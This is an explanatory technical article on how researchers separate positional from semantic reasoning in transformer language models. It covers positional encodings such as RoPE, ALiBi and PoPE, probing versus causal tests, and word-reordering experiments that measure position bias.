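# Separating positional from semantic reasoning in language models

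## What does it mean to say that a model used position rather than meaning?

In the passage "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it," most readers take "it" to mean the key, since a key is a tool and a box is a container. A language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, must also link "it" to one of the nouns to continue the story sensibly. The model may link it to the box because "box" is the most recent noun, or to the key because keys are things people use. Separating positional from semantic reasoning means finding out whether a given behaviour came from a process that depends on where words appear or one that depends on which words they are and what they mean.

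*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) pairs the example with a swapped version, "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it." If a model picks the key in the original order, it could be following the rule "take the tool" or the rule "take the first noun". The swapped order separates those two rules because the first noun is now the box, but "take the most recent noun" then gives the key as well. Telling all three rules apart therefore requires the model's answers to both orders.

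The example also has a weakness. Kerce and Fox count the key as the correct answer, but a box can be used too, so meaning favours the key without requiring it. *It Depends* (2025) uses a stricter test. A short passage introduces, for example, an owl and a drum, and the question is "Why can it fly?" Only the owl fits, because drums cannot fly. Here too, the experimenters change the order of the nouns to check for recency.

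### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The description below follows the standard account in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each word and punctuation mark in the example as one token and count from 0, so "key" is at position 3, "box" at 6 and "it" at 10.

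A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. From there on every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. If h is the running vector as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′).

The feed-forward part applies the same function to each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only place where one token can affect another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three further vectors from every running vector: a query, a key and a value. (The key vector has nothing to do with Tim's key.) For a querying token i and another token j, the head computes a score, the attention logit:

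s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one. Finally the head averages the value vectors with these weights and adds the result, after one more linear map, to the running vector of token i. If a head gives "box" a high score when "it" is the querying token, information about the box flows into the vector of "it", and later layers can work with it there.

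Models that write text are decoders. They have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Encoders, which process a whole text at once and are used for tasks such as search and classification, have no causal mask.

The letters i and j in the score are only labels. The formula does not use a token's position, so if two tokens trade places while their vectors stay the same, their scores also stay the same. Designers therefore have to add information about order separately, and *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives compact definitions of the usual ways to do it.

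The oldest method of encoding position adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so "it" enters the first layer as the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for position 10. Another method leaves the embeddings unchanged and adds a bias to the attention logit that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. T5 takes this bias from a learned table, while ALiBi uses a fixed penalty proportional to the distance.

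Today's open models commonly encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key vector by angles that grow with the token's index. The attention score is computed from the rotated vectors and depends on position only through the difference between the two tokens' indices. Different pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds. Fast pairs change noticeably with a shift of a single token, while slow pairs hardly change over long stretches of text.

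Some transformers have no explicit positional encoding (NoPE). An encoder of this kind cannot register token order. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) point out that a decoder can, at least in theory. The causal mask distinguishes positions because the first token attends to one token and the hundredth to a hundred.

### Several things called position, several called meaning

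"Position" can mean a token's absolute index, its distance from another token, its ordinal rank among items of a kind (second noun in a list), or its place in the document's structure, such as which sentence it belongs to. These coincide in the running example, but small edits make them differ, as the place of "box" shows.

| Text | Index of "box" | Distance from "it" | Rank in the list | Sentence, relative to "it" |
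|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim saw a key and a box. He used it. | 6 | 4 | second | previous |
| Monday came. Tim saw a key and a box. He used it. | 9 | 4 | second | previous |
| Tim saw a key and a box. Later that day he used it. | 6 | 7 | second | previous |
| Tim saw a coin, a key and a box. He used it. | 9 | 4 | third | previous |
| Tim saw a key and a box; he used it. | 6 | 4 | second | same |

A model that links "it" to the box in the first row could be using the rule "four tokens back" or the rule "second item". If the coin is added to the list, "four tokens back" still gives the box, but "second item" gives the key. If "Later that day" is added instead, "second item" still gives the box, but "four tokens back" gives the word "that". So "the model goes by position" may be true of distance but not of rank, or the reverse. "Recency" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a short distance or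 the last place in a list, however far away the list is.

The literature uses all these senses. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) use "position" to mean rank. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and a question about who loves pie, their positional mechanism registers that the pie is in the second clause and returns the name from that clause. This also depends on content, because "pie" in the question has to be matched to "pie" in the text before there is any rank to use. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) gave an encoder separate vectors for absolute index. They found that training turned these vectors into a representation of document structure, in which tokens of the same sentence cluster together in deeper layers.

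"Meaning" is also ambiguous. Gu and colleagues divide a token's vector into what the token is and where it is. "Content" is a convenient word for the first part, but it covers at least three things. The first is token identity, such as the fact that this token is "key" and not "wrench". The second is symbol matching. A model can connect "key" in "He used the key" to an earlier "key" without any information about what keys are for, and it could do the same with invented words. The third is lexical meaning, which the running example requires because "it" doesn't match "key" as a symbol and the link between them depends on keys being tools.

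Replacing "key" with "wrench" changes the token's identity but keeps the relevant meaning. A head that attends to the token "key" wherever it appears, but not to "wrench", responds to content but not to meaning in the sense that matters for Tim. Urrutia and colleagues call attention symbolic when the score follows a key vector regardless of its position. The term fits such a head well, but it should not be read as "semantic". By their definition every NoPE head is symbolic, since its scores depend only on the vectors. Those vectors may contain positional information from an earlier layer, so position can still affect a head that is symbolic by this definition.

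### Four claims of increasing strength

When someone writes that a model used position, the evidence may support any of these:

- Order sensitivity: the output changes when the order of the input changes.
- Tracking: the activity of some component, such as the weights of one attention head, varies with where tokens stand.
- Readability: an observer can recover a token's position from a hidden state, that is, from the model's internal vectors.
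- Cause: a positional channel produced the model's choice. A channel is any route inside the model by which position could influence the output, whether or not it has vectors of its own.

Each claim ventures more about the model's choice than the one above it. None follows from the one above it.

A model that is sensitive to word order isn't necessarily tracking position, because order is part of how sentences carry meaning. A model that relies entirely on meaning should still continue "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" differently. Swapping the key and the box is a better test because it leaves the facts unchanged. Even if that test shows that a model uses position, there may be no identifiable component responsible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that tend to repeat the most recent pronoun in a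 text even when it belongs to someone else. It found no distinct group of attention heads behind this tendency, only many heads with small effects.

A head can also track distance perfectly while the vector it writes to holds no record of that distance. Imagine a head that uses RoPE and always attends four tokens back. At "it", the head copies information about the box into the running vector. RoPE rotates query and key vectors but leaves values alone, so the copied information doesn't include how far back the box was. Lequeu and colleagues say that relative encodings in general act during the attention computation and leave no persistent trace of position in the hidden states. That is too strong as a rule for every transformer. Their experiments used encoders, and in a decoder the causal mask gives position another way into the vectors.

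The step from showing that a property is readable to showing that it affects the model's output has received the most attention. Researchers usually test readability with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a property out of hidden states. Barez and colleagues warn that a state can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. For example, if a model's designers add a vector for place 10 to the embedding of "it", a probe on the first layer will recover the number 10 even if every later layer ignores it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a similar case in image models that count objects. In their final layers, a probe can read the count from the vectors of individual image patches, but attention apparently no longer carries it to the vector from which the model answers.

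Researchers can also test directly whether a model uses a property, by deleting the information a probe relies on and measuring how much the model's behaviour degrades. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the best-known work of this kind as showing that how well a probe can decode a property need not match how much the task depends on it.

A signal can also be readable in a weaker or stronger sense. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, distinguishes between a signal that a probe can extract from familiar inputs and one that the same probe still reads correctly after the experimenters change the relevant factor. For example, if the tool always came first in the texts used to train a "first noun" probe, the probe may have learned to detect tools, and only texts with the noun order swapped would expose the mistake.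 Passing this harder test still doesn't show whether the model uses the signal to choose.

The strongest of the four claims does not imply the others, though. A distance bias can decide the model's choice without leaving anything for a probe to read, and order sensitivity can be absent too. In "Tim saw a box and a key", recency and meaning both favour the key, so an experimenter might disable either route and see no change in the answer, even though the model used both. Causal evidence has to come from interventions inside the model, on inputs where position and meaning lead to different answers.

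Sometimes a model's output can't be correctly attributed to position alone or meaning alone, because the task requires both. Gu and colleagues trained small transformers to report the distance between two trigger words hidden in a random sequence. To do this, the model has to identify the triggers by their content and then locate them relative to each other.

### What depends on the answer

One reason to distinguish position from meaning is to diagnose errors. In the texts that Trinley and colleagues used, a technician is given one pronoun, a customer may then appear with another, and the model has to supply the technician's pronoun in a final sentence. People make virtually no mistakes on this task, but earlier work found that adding a single sentence about another person cut models' accuracy by 34%. If the technician is "they", the customer is "he", and the model answers "he", it may have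 repeated the nearest pronoun. It may equally have relied on a stereotype about technicians, which comes from its associations with the word "technician" and not from word order. The wrong answer is the same either way, but a remedy aimed at recency would not correct the stereotype.

The distinction also matters for predicting how a model will handle longer inputs. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 two simple lookup tasks with extended reasoning turned off. In one, the last token is a number giving how many places back the answer is. In the other, the last token contains a letter, and the answer is the earlier token that starts with that letter. On sequences of 32 tokens, every model scored below 0.5 at counting back and above 0.88 at matching. At 100 tokens, the scores were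 below 0.1 and above 0.65. The researchers had predicted such a gap from a mathematical analysis of attention with RoPE and from small models whose internals they could inspect. They could not inspect the attention heads of the commercial models, so those results are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it. If the explanation is right, two models with equal scores on short texts can differ greatly on long ones, depending on which method each relies on.

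Kerce and Fox envisage audits in medicine, law and finance that would trace an output to named components, with one head responsible for recency and another for whether a word suits the context. If a medical system picked the wrong entity from a patient's record, its developers would check which of the two heads had been active. This is still a proposal, and the models in the paper are small, with 13 to 22 million parameters, and were trained on simple stories. The proposal also shows how easily a head's activity can be mistaken for the cause of an error. A recency head could be active when the system chose wrongly without having affected the choice, so a developer who disabled it on that evidence might not fix the error.

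## Why do position and meaning mix so early in a standard transformer?

A standard transformer combines position and content by the end of its first layer, whichever positional encoding it uses. Models with added position vectors sum them with the token embeddings before the first layer. RoPE makes that layer's attention logits depend on both distance and content. In a decoder, the causal mask gives the layer's output some information about position even if the model has no positional encoding.

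### Added position vectors: four terms in one score

Let c be a token's embedding and p the vector for its absolute index. The first layer receives only the sum, c + p. Each head turns this sum into a query and a key by means of two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K. If we leave out the division by √d, the attention logit between "it" (token i) and "box" (token j) is

s(i, j) = W_Q(cᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(cⱼ + pⱼ).

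Multiplying out gives four terms:

- content-content, W_Q cᵢ · W_K cⱼ, which depends on the words "it" and "box";
- content-position, W_Q cᵢ · W_K pⱼ, which depends on the word "it" and the index 6;
- position-content, W_Q pᵢ · W_K cⱼ, which depends on the index 10 and the word "box";
- position-position, W_Q pᵢ · W_K pⱼ, which depends on the indices 10 and 6.

The first term could be high because the head matches pronouns with nouns. The second would let a head direct attention from every pronoun to the start of the text. The last could be high because index 6 is four places before index 10. The softmax receives only the sum of the terms, so a logit of 3 could come entirely from the first term or entirely from the last.

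In the first layer, an experimenter can calculate the four terms because c and p are both entries in lookup tables. Deeper layers have no such tables, so the split becomes an assumption. Gu and colleagues make this assumption in their analysis but argue that a complete separation is almost impossible because position vectors are not perpendicular to embeddings. A stronger reason is that tens of thousands of embeddings will generally fill the whole space and leave no direction to position alone. Lack of perpendicularity isn't enough by itself, since two subspaces at an angle still allow a unique split if they share no direction. When the embeddings fill the space, a split is at best approximate, as in trained models where position vectors and embeddings lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

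T5 and ALiBi avoid the cross-terms in the first layer because they add only a distance bias to the attention logit. An experimenter can therefore set the content term to zero and keep the bias. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) does this with ALiBi models and points out that it is impossible with RoPE, where deleting the content also deletes the positional signal.

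### RoPE: content shifts the preferred distance

Each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates is an arrow in a plane. Suppose that in one plane the query has length a and angle α, and the key has length b and angle β. If θ is this plane's rotation per token, RoPE turns them by iθ and jθ, and the angle between them becomes (α − β) + (i − j)θ. If n = i − j is the distance and φ = α − β the angle that comes from content, this plane contributes

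a · b · cos(nθ + φ)

to the attention logit. The full logit adds up such contributions from all planes, each with its own θ.

Content therefore enters twice, through the lengths and through φ. Take a · b = 6 and a rotation of 10° per token:

| Case | Distance n | Content angle φ | Total angle | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0° | 40° | 4.60 |
| Same content, further away | 7 | 0° | 70° | 2.05 |
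| Different content, same distance | 4 | 30° | 70° | 2.05 |

Moving the token three places back and replacing it with a different token have exactly the same effect on the logit. Using more planes doesn't remove the ambiguity. Increasing the distance by a given amount rotates the key vector relative to the query by a fixed angle in each plane, so a key vector already rotated by those angles would give the same logit at the old distance, for any query. Whether a model has a token with such a key vector depends on its training, but the logit alone isn't enough to tell which change took place.

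The angle φ also determines the distance at which a plane responds most strongly, since the cosine is largest when nθ + φ = 0. This distance is four tokens back when φ = −40° and seven when φ = −70°. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) expresses the same result in complex numbers, with content setting a coefficient for each plane and distance rotating its phase. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that a purely positional factor is hard to isolate from the exact RoPE score, so it uses a simplified score to study the effect of position.

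### Removing the content angle

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, regard φ as a defect. A head may need to find a certain word at any distance, or any word at a certain distance, and φ gets in the way of both. Their alternative, PoPE, passes every coordinate of the query and key through the function ln(1 + eˣ), which always gives a positive number, and uses the results only as lengths. Each coordinate then contributes

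(length from query) · (length from key) · cos(nθ + b),

where b is a constant that the model learns in training and that doesn't vary with the input. Content can no longer move the preferred distance. It does still multiply the cosine, so a token with a shorter key vector could bring the contribution down from 4.60 to 2.05. "Decoupled" in the title should be read in this limited sense.

To test the idea, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues devised a task called Indirect Indexing. The model sees a string of 20 to 40 different letters, followed by one of those letters and a shift, and must name the letter at that shift from the given one. In QEOHoUbKfeSrMVNlCzXu, the letter three places to the left of "z" is N. After training on a million examples, the RoPE model was right 11.2% of the time and the PoPE model 94.8%. Models with learned position vectors reached 10.1%, and those with sinusoidal ones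 reached 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 52 letters. A model with RoPE on only half of its coordinates reached 28.5%. That model could use the other half to match letters without interference from position, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues infer that φ still made it hard to move a given number of places.

The gains are much smaller on ordinary text. PoPE reduced perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better) from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. Average accuracy on six language tasks rose by less than one percentage point at each of the three sizes tested.

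It is also unclear whether the gain on text comes from decoupling. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced ln(1 + eˣ) with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, content still had no influence on the angle, but perplexity in the smallest model returned to 21.55, the same as with RoPE. ReLU discards information, which may have cancelled a real benefit from decoupling. Still, the result shows that removing φ isn't enough by itself to improve perplexity.

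A later comparison was less favourable to PoPE. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models that differed only in how they encoded position. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, their paper, proposes a competing encoding. On text within the training length, every model trained with a positional signal had a perplexity between 17.2 and 17.5, against 21.0 for NoPE. On text two to four times the training length, PoPE's perplexity rose to 42.9, while RoPE's exceeded 450. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, by contrast, had found PoPE largely stable at ten times the training length.

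Lévy and colleagues' own encoding, DaRoPE, mixes position and content on purpose. In the slowly rotating planes, it replaces a token's index with a number computed partly from the token's running vector, so related tokens can count as close even when they are far apart in the text. In one test, the model had to recall a codeword given before a 2,048-token digression and ignore a false one introduced just before the question. The DaRoPE model succeeded 88.1% of the time and the best RoPE model 77.6%. A model can evidently do well without separating position from content, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that it separates them.

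### One head for a task that needs both

Gu and colleagues see an advantage in the coupling of position and content that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues want to remove. In their classification, additive encodings (position vectors, T5 and ALiBi) add positional terms to the attention logit, while multiplicative encodings, of which RoPE is the main example, multiply the content terms by a factor that depends on distance. They expected multiplicative encodings to do better on tasks that tie content to distance.

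They trained small decoders with six layers of 16 heads on two tasks. One was the distance task described earlier, with two trigger words. In the other, the model counted how often any of 20 trigger words occurred, so order didn't matter. They compared six versions of the model: position vectors, T5, ALiBi, RoPE, NoPE, and randomly initialised position embeddings.

RoPE learned the distance task fastest and reached 92.6% on test sequences. Position vectors came second. The model with random embeddings learned its training examples but could not generalise, ALiBi did poorly, and T5 and NoPE failed, with NoPE scoring 3.5%. In the counting task, ALiBi's fixed bias toward nearby tokens hurt performance the most, while RoPE scored 69.4% and NoPE 77.7%.

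RoPE succeeds on the distance task but fails at Indirect Indexing, even though both tasks combine content with distance. This may be because a head can adjust its content angles to suit a limited set of trigger words, whereas in Indirect Indexing the model must start from any of 52 letters and take a step whose size varies between examples.

Gu and colleagues then set the output of each head to zero, one at a time. In the RoPE model trained on distance, removing one particular head in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 60%, and removing any other head made almost no difference. An eight-layer model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear with NoPE on the distance task or with RoPE on the counting task.

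Gu and colleagues interpret that head as the product of a training bias, although it looks like a module for position. They argue mathematically, under idealised assumptions about early training, that RoPE gives some head a small initial advantage. This advantage grows exponentially as the learning signal passes back towards the first layer, until training no longer pushes the other heads to learn the same thing. They also trained RoPE models to add up several distances. These models were nearly perfect in training but failed on longer sequences, which they take as a sign that the head had not learned a reusable skill. This evidence is weaker, because the failure might come from the addition or from RoPE's general difficulty with long inputs.

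Multi-head latent attention, a design from DeepSeek, provides a more informative comparison. Every head calculates part of its score with RoPE and part without. The model with this design scored 88.3% on distance and 97.4% on counting, and no single head was indispensable, so the distance task doesn't require a specialised head. The ablation also doesn't show that the head dealt with position alone, because the task needs both content and distance.

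In another experiment, Gu and colleagues tested where a model keeps positional information. At each layer, they removed either the original position vector pᵢ or a random vector of the same length. The random vector was a control, since removing any vector of that length might do harm. In the model with position vectors, removing pᵢ consistently did more damage. In a hybrid with both position vectors and RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer. Gu and colleagues conclude that RoPE suppresses position in the running vectors and shifts it into the query and key matrices. But the first layers may instead have rewritten the same information in a different direction, which the experiment can't rule out because it removed only the original vector.

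### Position from the causal mask

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that decoders without positional encodings were competitive with standard ones, and that probes could predict a token's absolute position from its hidden state. They conjectured that these models rely on the causal mask, which lets later tokens attend to more predecessors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without the mask, reordering the input to such a model would only reorder its outputs.

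For example, suppose a head gives equal weight to every token it can see, and the first token, "Tim", has a distinctive value vector. At "box" the head sees seven tokens, so Tim's share of the average is 1/7. At "it" the head sees eleven, so the share is 1/11. The head's output therefore encodes the current token's position in how much of the first word's content it contains.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a NoPE decoder can recover absolute index in its first layer and use relative distance from the second layer on. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) objects that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it. The NoPE model that scored 3.5% on Gu and colleagues' distance task illustrates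 this gap. Still, some positional information is present before training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) summarises earlier work by Chi and colleagues reporting that hidden vectors in a newly initialised NoPE model vary less at later positions, as one would expect if later tokens average over more predecessors.

The mask also gives RoPE models access to a token's absolute index, although the rotations depend only on distance. The softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens, and that sum has more terms at later positions. If all logits were equal, the token four places back would get a weight of 1/11 for a query at index 10 and 1/101 for a query at index 100.

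Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much of the variation in attention is explained by absolute index after accounting for distance. The average was below 2%, with most of the effect in the first 25 tokens. When they removed the causal mask, the figure fell to 35% of its original value in a Llama model, 12% in a Mistral model and 9% in a Qwen model. They attribute what remained to positional traces in the running vectors. This split between the mask and the traces is approximate, because the models were trained with a mask but tested without one.

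### How position becomes content

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so changing the weights changes the content that reaches the querying token. Suppose a head at "it" gives "key" a content score of 1.5 and "box" a score of 1, and an ALiBi bias subtracts 0.2 for each token of distance. "Key" is seven tokens back and "box" is four, so their logits are 0.1 and 0.2. If we ignore the other tokens, "key" gets 48% of the weight, compared with 62% from content alone. The vector at "it" therefore receives more from "box" than from "key". A head in the next layer may respond only to content and still favour "box", because distance has already affected the content it receives.

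Each logit in this example is the sum of a content part and a distance part, but how much distance changes the weights depends on how far apart the content scores are. If the key's content score exceeded the box's by 5 instead of 0.5, the same distances would lower the key's weight only from 99.3% to 98.8%.

Ruscio and colleagues describe attention heads that use position to select content. Many heads direct most of their attention to the first token of a text. The Qwen model in their study doesn't place a special start marker there, so the first token varies from text to text. When the researchers varied only this token, its identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of two such heads' outputs. These heads would look positional from their attention patterns alone, but their outputs carry information about which token came first.

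The feed-forward part mixes position and meaning in another way. It works on one token's vector at a time, but by then the vector can hold both. For example, a unit might compute max(0, tool + early − 1), where "tool" is 1 if the token is a tool and "early" is 1 if it is near the start. The output is 1 for an early tool and 0 for everything else, so it depends on position and meaning together. Gu and colleagues suspect that feed-forward layers also spread positional information from a few of RoPE's frequencies to most of the others. Their experiments don't isolate this effect, though in models where only some heads used RoPE, the critical head sometimes moved to the second or third layer.

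### Bias that builds up over layers

These small influences, repeated over many layers, become a general preference for certain positions. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward parts. Each token can draw on earlier ones directly and through the tokens in between, so the first token has the most routes to influence the rest. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the first token's share of the total influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

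An ALiBi-style penalty works against this tendency. If the penalty is m per token, the most influential token after layer t lies about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. For m = 0.5, that is about 6 places at layer 4 and 18 at layer 12. So even if every layer gives nearby tokens the most weight, more distant tokens can have the most influence in the model as a whole. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect in the analysis, which considers only its slowest plane.

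Real models don't give all influence to the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward and so preserves the influence of recent tokens. They measured how strongly each layer's attention changes the running vectors and used this to predict the average influence of every position on the next word. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the mean distance between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without the residual stream. Many of the profiles were U-shaped, with most influence at the beginning and end. For the ALiBi models, the attention weights in this calculation contained no information about content. These results are strong evidence that architecture shapes the average profile. However, averages over a thousand texts do little to explain why a model chose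 the key over the box in one of them.

### Place and role go together in text

Language links position to meaning. In English, the actor usually comes before the verb and whatever is acted on comes after it, so a model can often identify the actor from either word order or word meaning. Gu and colleagues note that natural language contains no purely positional data. When the two cues agree, training on next-word prediction does little to make a model rely on one over the other.

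Wu and colleagues studied how training data influences positional bias in a controlled setting. Their models were given eight labelled items, then a ninth, and had to output the label of the earlier item from the same class. Matching content was always enough to solve the task, but in one version of the training data the matching item was always first or last. To measure the resulting bias, Wu and colleagues placed identical items at two positions and varied which carried the correct label. Two-layer models with RoPE or sinusoidal vectors had learned to favour both ends, while a model with only a causal mask favoured only the beginning, so the mask doesn't simply replace a positional encoding.

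In these experiments the U-shaped profile appeared only when the training data favoured both ends. Herasimchyk and colleagues trace the shape to architecture, but their prediction depends on the strength of attention in each layer, which comes from trained models and may have been influenced by their training text. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and both architecture and training text can contribute to a trained model's preference for the first or last position.

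## Can reordering the input separate the two?

The simplest test is to reorder the same words and compare the outputs. It requires no access to a model's internals, so researchers can also use it on commercial models. In the running example, an experimenter would show the model the key and the box in both orders, ask what Tim used, and repeat this with many other pairs of tools and containers.

### Two nouns in two places

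Suppose a model picks the key 80% of the time when the key comes last and 60% when it comes first (the numbers are invented). If its only other answer is the box, the results form a two-by-two table, with a row for each noun and a column for each position.

| | Noun comes last | Noun comes first | Effect of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Box | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Effect of noun | 40 points | 40 points | |

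The content effect is 40 points and the position effect is 20. Since the two answers always add up to 100%, both rows must show the same position effect, so this design can't reveal an interaction between noun and position.

An experimenter who tested only the order with the key last would see the model pick it 80% of the time, 30 points above chance, and might credit all 30 points to meaning. In fact, 20 come from the noun and 10 from its position. With the key first, position lowers the result by 10 points instead, to 60%, which makes the model look almost indifferent to meaning. Testing one order would be even more misleading for a model that ignores the nouns and picks the last one 80% of the time. It would also pick the key 80% of the time when the key comes last, and only the other order, where it would pick the key 20% of the time, would show that it relies on position.

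If content doesn't affect a model's choices, the model picks the key in a given place as often as it picks that place, so its rates across all the places add up to 100%. The invented model's rates of 80% and 60% add up to 140%, so content must affect its choices.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, applied this check to 400 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He hid the questions, showed the models only the four options, and put the correct option in each place in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. Both position and the wording of the options affected its choices, since its four accuracies add up to 143% and position alone would give 100%. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% in every place, for a total of 201%. Amazon's Nova Pro had a total of 109%, which is statistically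 indistinguishable from chance.

In a larger test with the options in their published order, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing. It answered A to 92% of the questions, and A was correct in 29% of them.

Kerce and Fox report figures for both orders of the Tim sentences, but only for an attention head, not for the model's answers. The head's weight on "key" was 0.303 in one order and 0.409 in the other. They say the higher weight came with the key last, but the sentence they print with it is "Tim saw a key and a box", where the key comes first. Order therefore affected this head, but it is unclear which position got the higher weight.

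### What else changes when two words trade places

Swapping the key and the box changes several things at once, and each needs its own control.

| What the swap changes | Control |
|---|---|
| Distance to "it" | Neutral filler before the pronoun ("Later that day he used it"), which changes both distances but not the rank |
| First or second mention | A third noun at the start of the list, which changes the rank but not the distance |
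| Absolute index | A shifted start, for example after a neutral opening sentence |
| Neighbouring words | A separate, identical frame for each noun ("There was a key. There was a box.") |
| Plausibility of the order ("lock and key" is more usual than "key and lock") | Nonsense words ("a dax and a wug") |
| Which place holds the more suitable noun | Two nouns of the same category ("a key and a wrench") |

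Counterbalancing (showing every noun equally often in every position) should be used with all of these. It prevents a preference for a particular word from being mistaken for a preference for a position. It does not separate distance from rank, because every swap changes both.

Longer lists have too many possible orders to test, so researchers often rotate the list until each item has been in each position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies models as graders, uses ten rotations for a five-point scale. However, rotation leaves most neighbours unchanged, so if B directly follows A in the original list, it does so in nearly every rotation.

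Using nonsense words or same-category nouns has a drawback, because it removes the influence of meaning on the model's choice. Suppose being last adds 1 to a noun's score before the softmax. If two nouns are equally suitable, the model picks the last one 73% of the time. If meaning adds 5 to the key's score, the model picks the key 99.8% of the time when it is last and 98.2% when it is first. Position adds the same amount to the score in both cases, but its effect is easy to see only in the first. A large order effect with nonsense words is therefore weak evidence of how often position determines the choice between a tool and a container.

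No rewording removes the effect of the causal mask. In a decoder, the second noun's vector can include information about the first, but not vice versa. In "a box and a key", the vector for "key" may reflect the earlier "box" and so represent something like a key that opens the box. Swapping the two nouns would then also change the content that later layers receive.

Option letters are another confound in multiple-choice tests, since the first option is normally also option A. When Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or digits, Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9% to 10% of the time, so the letter A wasn't causing the low rate. But each set of labels ran in its usual order, and only scrambled labels (such as C, A, D, B) would separate the effect of being first from the effect of having the first label. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026),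 models wrote their own multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

Numbered documents cause the same problem. *RoToR* (2025) presents a method that makes a model insensitive to document order, yet its results still fluctuated when the documents were numbered, and steadied when titles replaced the numbers. The safest designs change one thing at a time. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) varies three things in separate tests: the numbering of the answer classes, the order of the worked examples, and the placement of those examples relative to the text to be classified.

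### Changing the indices and leaving the text alone

The complementary test keeps the words in their original order and changes only the position indices the model receives, so the plausibility of the text and each word's neighbours stay the same.

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) gave models sentences whose position indices started at a number such as 101 instead of 1. Models with absolute position vectors became much worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2's perplexity was lowest when the positions were not shifted.

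Sinha and colleagues note that their test doesn't apply to relative encodings. With RoPE, shifting every position by z leaves the distance between two tokens unchanged, since (i + z) − (j + z) = i − j. *SeqPE* (2025) gives this derivation and draws the same conclusion for ALiBi.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, confirmed the contrast on 33 public models with tasks such as copying words, adding numbers and looking up values. When they shifted all indices by 256, the twelve models with absolute vectors lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy. The 21 models with RoPE or ALiBi, run in 32-bit precision, changed only 40 of 948,000 answers across all the shifts tested. In a common 16-bit format, the ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024, which they attribute to rounding errors. An experimenter who overlooked the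 number format could mistake such errors for evidence that the model uses the absolute index.

Nor do the unchanged answers prove that RoPE models make no use of absolute index, since the edit leaves the causal mask in place.

Zhang and colleagues changed the distances between tokens by raising every position index after a certain point in the prompt, as if some tokens were missing there. A gap of 64 changed accuracy by up to 44 points and affected models with each of the three encodings. This shows that the models' computations depend on distance. It is weaker evidence that distance determines their answers to ordinary text, because such gaps are unlikely to have appeared in training and may just make the models perform badly. A gap of the same size at an irrelevant point in the text would be a useful control.

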